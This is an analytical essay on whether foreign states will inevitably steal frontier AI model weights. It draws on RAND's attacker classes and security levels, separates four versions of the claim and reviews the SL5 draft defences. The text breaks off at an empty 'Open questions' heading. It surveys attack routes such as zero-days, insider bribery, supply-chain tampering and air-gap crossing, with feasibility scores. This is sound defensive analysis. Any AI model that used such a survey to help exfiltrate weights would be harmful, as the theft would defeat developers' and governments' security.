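# Will States Inevitably Steal Frontier AI Weights? Strong and Weak Versions of the Claim

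## What are frontier weights, and which attackers is the claim about?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Security researchers therefore treat the theft of weights by a foreign state as a risk to national security as well as to business. People often say that such theft is inevitable, meaning that a determined state will take the weights of the best models whatever their developers do. Judging that claim requires knowing what the state would be taking and how large an effort "determined state" implies.

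### What a copy is worth

OpenAI describes model weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* (2024). A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and its weight files take up terabytes.

Frontier weights are expensive to produce. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. By July 2026, the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to estimates from the research institute Epoch AI charted in Poleg's *The price of the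 frontier*.

These sums leave out most of the cost of development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A thief gets the product of all that work while paying only for the theft. But a stolen copy reveals little about how the developer built the model beyond its architecture, according to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that its author describes as hasty.

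According to RAND's analysis, the thief still needs two things. The first is the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins. This is a small obstacle because the architecture contains far less information than the weights, many engineers have to know it, one of them could memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights anyway. The second is computing power for inference, which means running a trained model.

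The size of the second obstacle depends on what the thief wants to do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord 2025) considers a future in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times more compute on each answer. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling about fourfold a year. Running the model at the scale of today's leading services would cost him far more than he had saved on training. The argument that the savings would be small assumes a plateau in training compute that the cost figures do not show. Poleg's chart is still rising, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The argument about running costs is stronger, but it applies only to a thief who wants to serve millions of users. An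 intelligence service that wanted the model for a few hundred analysts or hackers would need much less compute.

A state probably would not want to serve millions of users. Banerjee points out that a thief without the developer's stock of chips could not compete on price, and that the developer could recognise its own model if the thief sold it openly. Private uses are more tempting. A thief can train away the model's safety restrictions, or use a model that its developer has not yet released to do AI research. The second use is the main worry of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 that works with security staff from the laboratories. The group's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is concerned with a laboratory that is close to automating AI research entirely and whose best model is worth more to it in internal use than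 in sales. A state that stole such a model would gain time in a race between countries, and the cost of a training run is a poor measure of that gain.

### Where the weights sit

If a developer could lock the files in a vault, guarding them would be a familiar problem. But a model is useful only when a machine has its weights loaded, and RAND lists five settings in which that happens:

- training, when the weights change continually across a large cluster of chips;
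- research on trained models, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose);
- internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model;
- public deployment through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which customers' software sends requests and receives answers;
- on-premises deployment, when another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

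Thiergart and colleagues add that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also needs direct access to the weights.

Public deployment rules out the simplest defence, an air gap, which is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. An air gap would keep remote intruders away from a training cluster, though it would make the cluster less convenient to use. But customers of an online service expect an answer within seconds at any hour, so the machines that compute the answers must have some path to the internet. RAND treats this need for constant availability as a basic constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate its models.

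The size of the files, by contrast, helps the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a technical paper on catching a thief who already controls the server, lists it as one of the defender's two advantages. The other is that a model server's work is predictable, because it consists of multiplying matrices and sending out text. The paper lists one main advantage for the attacker, which is that customers make an enormous number of calls to the model every day and stolen data can be hidden in that traffic.

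### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

Most of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The study is based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts (31, according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government information security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI companies, and two were specialists in insider threats.

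The team used this material to compile 38 attack vectors, each a way to reach the weights or get closer to them. They range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers, recruits planted by a foreign intelligence service, and armed break-ins. Most have precedents in attacks on other kinds of systems. The team also included a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several said it had been used in attacks that were never made public.

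The experts then helped to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The ratings assume that the victim is an ordinary technology company with basic protection. They also count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, even if the attacker needs several more attacks to get them out. A 5 for a state attacker is therefore not an estimate of its chance of completing a theft from a well-defended laboratory. Each rating also covers a single operation, so an attacker who tries many times has a better chance than any one rating implies. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the ratings are least certain for the strong attackers that the inevitability claim is about.

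RAND sorts the attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reprints both scales in full. The sizes are rough ceilings for each class.

| Class of attacker | People, time and budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
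| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with little money and good access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
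| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, one year, $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: plausibly stops most such operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds more. For example, SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

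RAND defines a system at SL5, its highest security level, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by "the top cyber ...". This is a weaker standard than the one for the four lower levels, where RAND writes that the system "can likely thwart" its attackers. The word "most" weakens it further, since a system could meet the definition and still lose its weights to one exceptional operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently attainable, but the definition does not require perfect security, so the claim that no defence is perfect is not an argument against SL5.

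RAND's SL scale is sometimes confused with the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. ASL-3 does not mean SL3, and the policy itself uses RAND's scale to recommend security roughly in line with SL4 for defence against well-resourced thieves.

### How big is a determined state?

The inevitability claim is about the attacker in the bottom row of the table, a top-tier state attacker. This means one of the most cyber-capable state institutions running an operation that it ranks among its top priorities. Thiergart and colleagues design their standard against this attacker. Using RAND's numbers, they describe the attacker as the equivalent of about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, drawing on infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. Because the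 numbers come from RAND, the agreement between the two documents doesn't independently confirm them. The numbers define a class of attacker and don't measure any known operation.

RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An operation at the $1 billion ceiling would use more than a quarter of that budget if the money were spent in a single year. It would also cost more than North Korea allegedly invests in cyber operations in a year, which RAND puts at around $400 million to $800 million. Very few governments could run such an operation, and those few could not do it often. By RAND's definitions, the top nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to them.

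The budget understates what such a state can do. The state already has tools and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws that it paid for in earlier operations, so another attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND also warns that most attacks of this kind never become public, and that defenders should expect methods they have not seen.

"A determined state" can mean two quite different opponents. An intelligence agency that has a hundred people spend a year targeting an AI laboratory counts as determined, and SL4 is meant to stop most attempts of that sort. A laboratory faces an OC5 operation only if it is among the few most important targets of one of the world's most capable governments. Outsiders can only guess whether any government ranks frontier weights that highly today. Thiergart and colleagues expect automated research to have strategic value, which is a reason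 to think that some government eventually will.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A government that uses its powers against a company within its own borders is harder to defend against, but people who call theft inevitable seldom mean this case.

### What does not count as taking the weights

Discussions of AI espionage often conflate several kinds of loss. Distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another, is the one most easily mistaken for weight theft. The new model picks up some of the old one's abilities but has its own weights, and whoever trains it has to supply the computing power. RAND's list blurs this distinction by including distillation among its 38 vectors, since its scope covers "mimicry" of weights. The distinction matters for the inevitability claim because even if a developer guarded its weight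 files perfectly, a rival could still distil the model from the answers the developer sells. Successful distillation is therefore not evidence that the files are poorly guarded.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stealing weights gives the thief a working model at once, while stealing a new training method lets him build better models, perhaps several generations of them, if he also has the chips, data and engineers. Research ideas are also harder to guard. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a conversation, whereas weights take up several terabytes, so a laboratory may lose its methods even if its weights stay secure.

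Lastly, a customer might misuse a paid account, for example to get help with a cyberattack. The customer uses the model on the developer's machines, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close the account. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own hardware faces none of these controls, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

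## What different claims are made by saying that theft is inevitable?

People who agree on what counts as taking the weights can still mean different things when they call the theft inevitable. Some mean that no defence could work. Others mean that a company that adopted a working defence would lose its place in the market. Still others mean only that today's laboratories have not built a working defence, and some simply predict that the theft will happen. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, so evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

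### Four claims about probability

The probability that a state gets a usable copy of the weights depends on the defence D, the effort E the state makes and the time T it has. We write this probability as P(D, E, T). It is conditional on the state making that effort, and does not measure how likely the state is to do so.

A defence can usefully be called sufficient if it keeps P at or below some threshold s. If it had to bring P down to zero, no defence would be sufficient, and the claim that theft is inevitable would be true but trivial. The choice of s is a matter of judgement. The word "most" in RAND's definition of SL5 suggests a success rate for attackers of under one half. A government worried about a model that could automate AI research might insist on one in ten. RAND attaches no such numbers to its levels, so two people who both appeal to SL5 may disagree about s without noticing.

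In all four versions below, E is the effort of a top-tier state attacker, and T and s stay the same.

| Version | Defences it covers | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | Every defence, at any cost, that leaves the model usable | P(D, E, T) is above s for all of them |
| Infeasibility | Every defence that a private company could pay for and organise while staying competitive | P(D, E, T) is above s for all of them |
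| Current-weakness | The defences that the laboratories have in place today | P(D, E, T) is above s for all of them |
| Eventual-theft | Whatever defences exist during the period | The probability that some state takes frontier weights within T is close to 1 |

The impossibility version must include the condition that the model stays usable, because otherwise a company could refute it by deleting its weights. But "usable" is vague. It could mean running the model for a few researchers on an isolated cluster, or serving millions of customers over the internet, which is much harder to protect. Serving customers is a commercial requirement, so anyone who includes it in the condition is already partly claiming that preventing theft is infeasible rather than impossible.

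Only the eventual-theft version, as the table states it, makes theft close to certain. A defence that let one operation in three succeed would fail a threshold of 20 percent, even though it stopped most operations. Theft would not be "inevitable" in that case, so the impossibility version justifies the word only in a stronger form, in which P stays close to 1 whatever the defence.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed seem to have held the stronger form, claiming that no system could ever present "a significant hurdle" to an OC5 operation. At the other extreme, some thought the SL3 benchmark would already be enough against every attacker. RAND takes neither position. It judges that nobody can currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles. This judgement does not cover systems without an internet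 connection, purpose-built equipment, or anything engineers develop later. RAND's description of SL5 as "currently not possible" is therefore easy to mistake for the stronger claim if read without these limits.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, clearly states the infeasibility version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He sees no "plausible path" to protecting Anthropic's weights against state-backed programmes within about two years, except pausing AI development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. This is a claim about feasibility because he allows that a defence might exist for a company willing to stop, or to offer its models only in very limited settings. He discusses what a company would need "if model weights became a top target"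 for the best-resourced states, so he is not predicting a theft.

The current-weakness version is usually limited to a particular time. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, says that "as things stand now" the leading laboratories "are the security equivalent of swiss cheese". The article draws on an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which describes, among other things, attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Such sabotage is a sign of poor protection, but the ability to switch off a data centre does not show that an attacker can copy several terabytes out of it.

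### What follows from what

The impossibility, infeasibility and current-weakness versions make the same claim about three groups of defences. The impossibility version covers every defence available to someone with unlimited money, the infeasibility version covers those a competing company can adopt, and the current-weakness version covers those competing laboratories have in place today. Each group contains the next, so a claim that is true of every defence in one group is also true of every defence in the next. The impossibility version therefore implies the infeasibility version, which in turn implies the current-weakness version.

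The last step holds only for companies now competing. A government laboratory might run a defence that no competitor could afford, and the infeasibility version would not cover it. The attacker, period and threshold also have to stay the same from one claim to the next. For example, a claim about a billion-dollar operation lasting several years does not support a conclusion about a single intrusion next month.

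Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose a completely isolated facility could keep the weights safe but would slow research so much that any company using it fell behind. Then the infeasibility version would be true and the impossibility version false. Or suppose a company could build a sufficient defence without falling behind but has not finished building it. Its current weakness would be real, but the infeasibility version would be false. This second case deserves to be taken seriously because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, secure buildings and specialised hardware need years of planning and cannot be added at short notice. A laboratory could therefore be capable of reaching SL5 and still be a long way from it today.

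Claims about weaker attackers can also support claims about states. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could currently extract the weights of Anthropic's model Claude "without too much difficulty". RAND defines each class of attacker as having all the capacities of the classes below it, so on that scale a top-tier state should succeed wherever a corporate team can. The inference is weaker here because Amazon and Google run Claude in their own data centres, and a foreign intelligence service does not start with that access. Habryka did not predict that the two companies would steal the weights, and he said that doing so would carry great business and reputational risks.

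The same gap separates the eventual-theft version from the other three. Those three describe what would happen if a state tried, so forecasting theft from them requires the further claim that a state will try before the defences improve enough. Let *a* be the probability that a top-priority attempt comes while the defences are still weak, and *p* the probability that such an attempt succeeds. The probability of theft by this route is then *a* × *p*. If *p* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.4, the result is 0.36, so theft is less likely than not even though the defence would probably fail under attack. Even the impossibility version doesn't imply that theft will happen, because a state that no defence could stop may have other priorities.

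Evidence about security bears on *p*, and evidence about motives bears on *a*. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* takes China's strong incentives as given and treats its hackers' means as a separate question. It cites an FBI estimate that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. An estimate that large suggests that China habitually steals commercial secrets, which makes some attempt on the laboratories likely. But it is not evidence that frontier weights are among the few targets that get an OC5 operation.

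In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) was more cautious. He suggested that China "may want to steal" AI technology, both to help its own industry and to undercut American markets and influence. He lists weights alongside algorithms, the tacit knowledge needed for training, and chips. He also thinks China appears to have a different goal from the American companies, which want the most capable systems regardless of cost. If he is right, Beijing may value the very best model less than its developer does, and *a* would be lower for an operation against that model.

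The timing of an attempt is just as uncertain. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues also note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers, the models most worth stealing, by 2028. The two dates are so close that a one-year delay in either could determine whether an attacker faces today's defences or much better ones.

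Conversely, the eventual-theft version can be true while the impossibility version is false. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked in a city centre for a year will probably lose it, though a lock might well have saved it. A laboratory might likewise lose its weights by putting off measures it knew about and could afford. The theft would confirm the forecast but would not show that prevention had been impossible. A theft could even happen despite a sufficient defence, since a 20 percent threshold still allows one operation in five to succeed.

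### Details that change the meaning

Even people who have the same version of the claim in mind may disagree because they fill in its details differently, such as who the thief is. "Some state will steal the weights" is more likely to be true than "China will steal the weights". If five states each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The true figure would be lower because the chances would not be independent. All five states would face the same defences, and a defence that stopped one would probably stop others. Very few states can mount an OC5 operation in any case.

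The choice of model has a similar effect. Several companies may have frontier models, and a thief who would accept any of them can target the company with the worst security. A thief who needs the best model has to attack its owner, which may keep the model for internal use, where fewer machines hold the weights and none of them serves customers. The theft of some frontier weights can therefore be inevitable even if the theft of the most valuable weights is not.

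Estimates of a state's chances also depend on what counts as one attempt. Repeated attempts improve those chances, but a single OC5 operation may already include dozens of separate intrusions, approaches to employees and attacks on suppliers. Raising the success rate of a whole operation to allow for repeated intrusions therefore counts those intrusions twice. Whether a long enough run of attempts makes theft certain is a separate question that depends on how the hazard changes over time.

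The timing of the theft also matters, because weights lose value as they age. If training costs keep falling fourfold each year, the rate Ord gave, a thief who waited two years for a copy would save only a sixteenth of what it would have saved him at the start. A state that eventually stole a model everyone else had overtaken would count as a case of "theft at any time", but few people who worry about weight theft have that outcome in mind.

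Whether the infeasibility version is true may depend on whether the company has government help. RAND expects a laboratory will probably need help from the national security community to carry out all the SL5 measures. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without the government. A company with official help has more defences to choose from, and it could meet the threshold even if no company could do so alone.

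People who say "theft is inevitable" could be making very different forecasts. One is that some state will one day obtain some model that was once at the frontier, which is a fairly safe prediction. Another is that China will take the best American model within two years, while it is still the best, which is a much riskier prediction.

### What would refute each version

A single sufficient defence would refute the impossibility version, even if it cost a hundred billion dollars, belonged to a government and served no customers. It would be hard to show that a defence was sufficient. Five years without a known theft would not be enough, because perhaps nobody had made a top-priority attempt, or perhaps a thief had left no trace. A better test would be for a leading intelligence agency to attack the system with the money, time and methods of an OC5 operation, and fail. An argument from the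 system's design might also be enough. For example, an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, might be tight enough that a full copy could not get out over the network during the model's useful life. The designers would still have to rule out someone physically removing a disk. No number of thefts could prove the impossibility version, because each would show only that one defence had failed.

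To refute the infeasibility version, it is not enough to publish a sufficient defence; a company must also be able to run it without falling behind. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a version 0.1, and they acknowledge that today's commercial AI chips don't meet some of its requirements. Their protected network has no outside connection and is meant for developing, training and internally using models. If a laboratory adopted it and kept pace with its rivals, that would refute the infeasibility version for internal models, but not for models that answer the public. A law that imposed the same security costs on every competitor could make a defence feasible without any new technology, because no company would lose ground to the others by paying them. Rivals in countries without such a law might still pull ahead.

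The current-weakness version is easier to test and goes out of date faster. It would be undermined if a realistic attack, at the scale of a top-tier state, failed to get past the defences a laboratory actually uses and reach the weights. If one laboratory withstood such an attack, that would refute the claim that all laboratories are weak, but not the more modest claim that at least one is. One may be enough for a thief who has no preference among models. The lack of any publicly known theft is poor evidence against this version, which is about what would happen if a state tried.

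A forecast that states will eventually steal frontier weights cannot be refuted unless it includes a date, because a believer can always answer that the theft is still to come. "Some state will take frontier weights by the end of 2030" can turn out to be false, but somebody would still have to judge whether no theft had happened or one had gone unnoticed. A forecaster who gave theft a 90 percent chance would also not strictly be wrong if it did not happen, because the forecast allowed a 10 percent chance of that. A long series of such forecasts would be a fairer test, but we are unlikely to have one.

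### One comment, two wordings

Habryka returned to the subject in a 2026 comment on Karnofsky's post. Anthropic had just separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Habryka recalled telling people, online and at many events, that "robustness to state-backed hacking programs was unachievable", but later in the comment he wrote that such security was "not achievable unless very drastic actions were taken".

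On its own, "unachievable" asserts the impossibility version, with no exception, price or date attached. The rest of the passage narrows the claim considerably. Habryka added "and extremely unlikely", which would be odd to say of something strictly impossible. He then advised people to assume that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security thresholds before it had to meet them, so he was talking about one company and a deadline set by the progress of its own models. The standard was also vague. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, explains that the company had intentionally left the later safety levels undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed programmes.

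Another remark in the comment shows that by "unachievable" Habryka means the infeasibility version of the claim. Habryka saw the commitments as a clear sign that Anthropic would have to "implode itself" or change them drastically. If a company could keep its promise only by destroying itself, the obstacle is how much it would have to sacrifice for the defence.

The wording with "unless" is more careful but still ambiguous. Strictly, it means that drastic action is necessary for security against states, not that it would be enough. Someone who holds the impossibility version could agree, because if nothing works, then nothing short of drastic action works either. Most readers will take it to suggest that drastic action would succeed, and on that reading Habryka denies the impossibility version. Which version he asserts instead depends on what "drastic" means. He is claiming infeasibility if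 the necessary actions would ruin a competing company, but only that ordinary measures are too weak if a company could take those actions and survive. His remark about imploding again points to infeasibility.

Habryka supported his view by pointing out that attackers have had the advantage in cybersecurity for decades and that "practically no large IT project" has achieved security against states. This is good evidence about the defences that organisations build under ordinary pressures of cost and convenience. It supports the current-weakness version and gives some support to the infeasibility version. It is much weaker evidence for the impossibility version, because the failures of projects that never took drastic measures are not evidence that such measures fail. "Practically no" also allows for exceptions, and one real exception would refute the impossibility version.

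The comment also contains a forecast. Habryka remembered telling people who wanted to beat China in AI that "China will just steal the weights if you make really powerful AI". This is the eventual-theft version of the claim, applied to China and to really powerful AI. It depends on what China would choose to do, which neither the word "unachievable" nor the record of large IT projects covers.

Readers confuse these claims partly because the meaning of words like "can't" and "unachievable" depends on context. When someone says "I can't come to dinner", the listener infers the limits from the situation and doesn't assume that coming is physically impossible. Habryka's readers could interpret "unachievable" in the same way while they had the discussion of Anthropic's policy in front of them. Someone who later hears only that a well-informed critic called security against states unachievable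 lacks that context, and will probably take the word to mean strictly impossible.

Shifts between the claims are harder to notice because the stronger claims imply the weaker ones. Anyone who believes that theft is impossible to prevent also believes that today's laboratories are weak, so each new report of bad security seems to confirm both beliefs. If a sceptic challenges the strong claim, the believer can answer with evidence for the weak one and feel that he has defended the same position. The shift is also harder to notice when the difference has no practical effect on the listener. A security chief planning next year's budget would probably do the same thing whether a perfect defence was impossible or merely out of the company's reach. The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to pay for isolated data centres, because the money would be wasted if a perfect defence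 was impossible but might buy a working defence if it was only out of the company's reach.

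## Is theft impossible to prevent at any cost?

### One opening is enough

The usual argument for the impossibility version is that a defender has to close every route to the weights, because an attacker needs only one. RAND treats many of its attack vectors as independent routes. Money spent on securing software does not make up for a gap in physical security, and a laboratory that guards its main copy well can still lose the model through a forgotten second copy. If an attacker had 38 independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.9³⁸, or about 2 percent.

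Top-tier states can also use routes that the defender does not know exist. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker has not discovered and so has not repaired. RAND found in 2017 that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outsider finding it. Chinese law requires people who discover zero-days to tell the state before they tell the maker. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can probably defeat the monitoring software as well.

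Instead of breaking in through software, a state can bribe or threaten an employee, place its own recruit on the staff, or tamper with equipment before the laboratory receives it. Better engineering cannot remove this problem entirely, because as long as the model is usable, some people must be able to use it and others must be able to repair the machines. RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

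Even disconnecting a network from the outside world has not always kept states out. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, exploited at least four zero-days and reached machines that had no internet connection. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware that had crossed air gaps on USB drives over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Some classified networks run automatic tests for accidental links to the internet, and one expert told RAND that such links occurred about 300 times a year. American intelligence agencies have far more practice at keeping secrets than any AI company, yet they have suffered severe breaches. In 2017, for example, WikiLeaks published a collection of the CIA's hacking tools.

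RAND warns that most top-tier attacks never become public. Someone who believes theft can't be prevented at any cost can therefore argue that the known breaches are only a small sample, and that this sample includes the best-guarded systems in the world.

### What RAND's experts thought states could do

RAND scored the feasibility of the 38 attack vectors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). At least half received a 5 for an OC5 operation, and about three-quarters received a 4 or 5. For an OC4 operation, the more routine kind of state attack, only about a quarter received a 5. The table gives RAND's scores for some of the main kinds of attack.

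| Kind of attack | OC3: syndicates and insiders | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with suppliers' code or equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or extorting employees | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Using zero-days in large numbers | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a recruit on the staff | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Entering an air-gapped network | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
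| Breaking encryption or authentication | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Side channels (reading secrets from signals that equipment leaks, such as radio emissions) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For most of these scores, the experts assumed a victim with only basic protection. But where a vector consists of overcoming a particular defence, they assumed that the victim had that defence. RAND's example is breaking into protected hardware, and entering an air-gapped network is presumably another. The scores for these vectors are lower, and they are the best guide to how a strong defence would hold up. An OC5 operation gets a 4 against an air gap and a 3 against protected hardware, while an OC4 operation gets a 2 against each.

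A 4 for crossing an air gap is still a high score, and no cautious designer would rely on an air gap alone. But the score does not cover getting several terabytes of data out, which an attacker would still have to do after getting in. The experts also disagreed most about some of the relevant capabilities, particularly side channels and large stocks of zero-days.

### What past breaches can and cannot show

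Spies have entered isolated networks, so isolation is not certain to work. To show that it usually fails, let alone that it always does, we would need to know what share of the isolated networks that states attacked were breached.

Nobody outside a few governments knows that share. Seventeen families of malicious software in 15 years is a little more than one a year, but there is no matching count of failed attempts. RAND collected its examples by looking for successful attacks of each kind, which was the right way to find out what is possible but cannot yield a failure rate. Secrecy hides failures as well as successes, since a state has no reason to announce a failed operation and the target may never have noticed it. The 300 accidental links a year are also hard to interpret. Each is an opportunity for a spy, but a brief link is not a theft, and the figure exists only because the networks'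 operators were testing for such links.

The best-known breaches also differ from weight theft in what the attackers had to do. Stuxnet's makers had to get a fairly small program into a facility and damage some machines, but they didn't have to get a huge file out. Someone who steals documents or hacking tools can profit from each item separately, and a password or encryption key is only a few bytes long. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and part of a model is worth far less than the whole. A thief therefore has to get in and then either transfer all that data undetected or physically carry it out of the building.

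Researchers have sent data out of air-gapped computers using ultrasound from internal speakers and radio signals from ordinary cables, but these channels are too slow to be of much use for getting model weights out. According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel for the same reason. A side channel could still reveal the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, but the thief would also need to obtain that copy.

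Size protects a file only if somebody restricts how much data can leave. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of a frontier model, because an access token, a kind of digital key, granted more access than its creator intended. Most of the breaches in this section hit networks that carried many kinds of information for many purposes, and none tested a defence designed around one large file.

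The arithmetic about 38 routes also treats each route as a single barrier with the weights directly behind it, whereas SL5 requires eight independent layers of defence. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, his chance of getting through all eight on one route is 1 in 256, and his chance of succeeding on at least one of 38 such routes is about 14 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and they are too favourable to the defender if the layers are not really independent. A bribed administrator or a flaw in widely used software might defeat four layers at once. But the example shows that, depending on the design, the number of barriers on each route can outweigh the attacker's advantage in having many routes.

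The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research indicating that AI data centres "may be unable to withstand attacks" from the most sophisticated actors. This evidence about present-day facilities supports the current-weakness version, but it does not settle the impossibility version either. To test that version, we need to examine the best defence anyone has designed, even if it has not been built.

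### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public design is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026). It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, written as additions to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. A complete SL5 system would need many more measures. About a hundred people took part in the technical work, including some government security specialists.

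#### Networks and enclaves

The design has two nested boundaries. The outer one surrounds the air-gapped SL5 Network, which can link several buildings. Within it are weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must sit in a single facility. A laboratory can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

Most researchers would work outside the enclaves. They could query a model inside but could not write and run code there interactively. Staff would have to test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters an enclave. Experiments that AI models design and run would also take place outside, in confined environments on the wider SL5 Network. A remote thief would therefore have to get the weights out of an enclave and then across the air gap.

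In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, a hardware device limits the data that can leave each enclave over the network. The limit is meant to prevent theft by that route even if the laboratory never notices the attempt. They give no figure for it, and each organisation would set its own according to the size of its model and the threat it expects. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows, such as a copy of the model for another enclave, have to carry it on encrypted physical media.

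#### Buildings and chips

The buildings would follow rules adapted from those for rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier with shielding against radio leaks. The designers would forbid wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes require them. Visitors would enter one at a time through pairs of interlocking doors. The racks that hold the most sensitive machines would have their own extra shielding.

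The SL5 design also protects the weights from the host computer that normally works alongside an AI chip, because a hacker may be able to take over the host. Data stays encrypted until it is inside the chip, and the chip encrypts it again before the host can see it. The chip runs only signed code, can refuse the host access to its memory, encrypts its traffic with other chips and resists physical tampering. A hacker who controlled the host would then have no readable copy of the weights to steal.

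Chips now on sale have security gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends partly on the host's processor, and commercial manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attack. Current designs also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to cause a leak. Thiergart and colleagues point to a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the host's processor. They also suggest restricting the chips to verified programs, which would not require the manufacturer's help but might be more complicated to run.

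#### People

The staff rules are meant to counter bribery, extortion and planted recruits. RAND gave OC5 operations a 5 for each of these. The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company also interviews employees in the top two levels and their references. The company rechecks people at the highest level every 13 months. Only they may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the highest level.

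Under two-person control, a state has to corrupt two people who work together, or deceive one of them in front of the other, which is harder than bribing a single engineer. How much harder depends on the vetting, because a state that can place one recruit may be patient enough to place two.

#### Open questions

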